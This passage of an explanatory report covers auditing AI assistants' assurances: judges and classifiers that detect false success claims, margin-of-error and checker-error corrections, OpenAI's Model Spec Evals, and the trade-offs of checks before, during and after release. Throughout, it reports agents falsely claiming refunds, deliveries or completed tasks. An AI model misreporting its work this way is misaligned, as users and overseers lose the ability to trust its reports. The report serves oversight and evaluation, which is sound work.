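Advani recommends a simple statistical classifier that looks for telltale words and actions. On customer-service tasks it hadn't seen before, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because false successes made up nearly half the runs in the judge's test but only about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs could have found only about 21% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, and by that measure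 the classifier still seems to have been better, but by much less than 72% against 13% suggests. Its AUROC was also lower (0.69) when it moved between the airline and shop tasks, and half its flags were false alarms.

An auditor should therefore use judges and classifiers to choose which runs to examine, then check each claim against the state of the system. If the agent reported a refund, the auditor should check that the payment company has a record of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. If the agent and the judge both look at the same out-of-date copy of the checkout page, they can both wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

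An auditor has to look in the right place. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores an application before deciding what to check. Scripts written without this exploration sometimes queried the wrong location, and their false-positive rate was roughly four times as high. The verifier gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. The auditor also needs to know what had been done by the time of the report, since an agent can falsely report a delivery and then deliver an hour later.

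### How precise is the result?

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant kept 170 of 200 promises, or 85%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true share is probably between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many promises, and a margin of one point would take about 4,900.

Estimates from small groups are much less certain. If only 20 of the 200 promises involved overnight work and the assistant kept 17, the share is still 85%, but the margin of error is about 16 points. Comparisons between versions are also uncertain. If the next version keeps 180 of 200 promises, the 5-point improvement has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

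The formula assumes that the promises are independent. If they came from 40 conversations with five promises each, one crashed job could break all five promises in a conversation. In the extreme case where each conversation's promises always succeed or fail together, the audit has only 40 independent outcomes and the margin is about 11 points. The auditor should then calculate the margin from conversations instead of individual promises.

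### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

An auditor with thousands of assurances will probably need an automatic checker to flag the failures, and the share it flags is not the failure rate. Let s be the share of real failures it catches and f the share of good assurances it wrongly flags. Then

failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a checker catches 90% of failed assurances, wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and flags 260 of 1,000 assurances in total. The failure rate is then (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%, rather than the 26% flagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Statisticians developed it for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula.

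The auditor has to estimate s and f by labelling some assurances by hand, which adds uncertainty. With labels for 100 failures and 100 good assurances, the corrected estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Most of that comes from uncertainty in f, because f applies to the good assurances, which are the majority. Labelling 150 good assurances and 50 failures would reduce the margin to about 6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample to find the best split.

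The correction magnifies errors when s − f is small, and it is impossible when s equals f, because the checker is then no better than guessing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores verifiers by the same difference, using 637 matched pairs of one faulty run and one clean run.

Even if s and f stay the same, the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are real failures, depends on how common failures are:

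| True failure rate | Flags per 1,000 assurances | Real failures among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 20% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 2% | 116 | 18 | 16% |

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because there are so many good assurances to flag by mistake. This helps explain why 69% of the flags from Tang and colleagues' checker were right on their benchmark, but only 14% were right in ordinary chat logs. The stories and drafted emails in those logs also misled the checker, so its false-alarm rate had probably changed too. An auditor should therefore measure a checker's detection rate and false-alarm rate on the kind of conversation being audited.

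### Does OpenAI test its models' promises?

OpenAI publishes a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec, its rules for how they should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in those rules. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and the user asks for three, so the model should write one. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a note on what compliance means in that case. The reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

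The test can't show whether a model keeps its promises. It uses only text, and the public version doesn't cover agents, which OpenAI tests internally. If a reply promises a report for Friday, the test grades it immediately, before the report is due. At most, the test could catch a model promising something it plainly can't do, or claiming to have done it, but two or three conversations for each point are too few to show much about how often that happens. OpenAI also released the test in March 2026, five months before adding the section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

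### Checks before, during and after use

Someone can check assurances before the assistant is released, while it is working, or after the results are in.

| | Before release | While it runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can find | Impossible promises and false reports on test tasks | False or impossible assurances, before the user relies on them | Whether real promises and fixes held |
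| What it misses | Problems that arise only with real users | Later failures, such as a crash overnight | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late for the first users |
| Main cost | Repeating the tests for each new model or tool | Extra computing and delay on every reply | Staff time, and waiting for results |
| Privacy | Few concerns if the test data is invented | The checker reads live conversations and files | Someone has to store conversations and obtain outside records |

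Tests before release provide the best evidence, because the testers control the whole environment. They can inspect every database and move a simulated clock to Friday morning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions that a real service may not allow the same access. Thorough grading can also take a lot of time and computing. OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the guide to the test's software, shows a single pass taking 40 minutes and using 33 million grader tokens. The published scores used 20 replies to each prompt and five grades for each reply, which is about 100 times as much grading.

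Checking an assistant's results can prevent harm, but it will also block some good work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked agents' results on simulated shop-service tasks before they went out. It stopped 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. With the verifier, 21% of all tasks ended with an accepted but false claim of completion, compared with 58% without it. The agents completed hardly any more tasks correctly, so the benefit came from stopping false reports.

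A checker should be able to read the system without changing it. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an auditor inspects files, logs and tests for itself, treats the agent's report as unverified, and may not alter anything relevant to the task. But if a company lets a checker read customers' payment records, those records could leak from one more place.

Only a later audit can show whether the fix lasted, and a longer wait means somebody has to keep more personal data. Tang and colleagues released only totals from their chat-log study because the checker's output quoted what people had written. One way to keep less data is to delete the conversation and save a single line with the assurance, its date and the evidence that would settle it. Zhao similarly recommends that independent records include only the fields needed to reach a verdict.

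The EU's AI Act will make some records more common. From 2 December 2027, it will require AI systems in listed high-risk uses to be able to log events automatically, and from August 2028 the same duty will apply to certain regulated products. But Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could keep every log the law requires and still have no record of whether the user got the report by 9:00.
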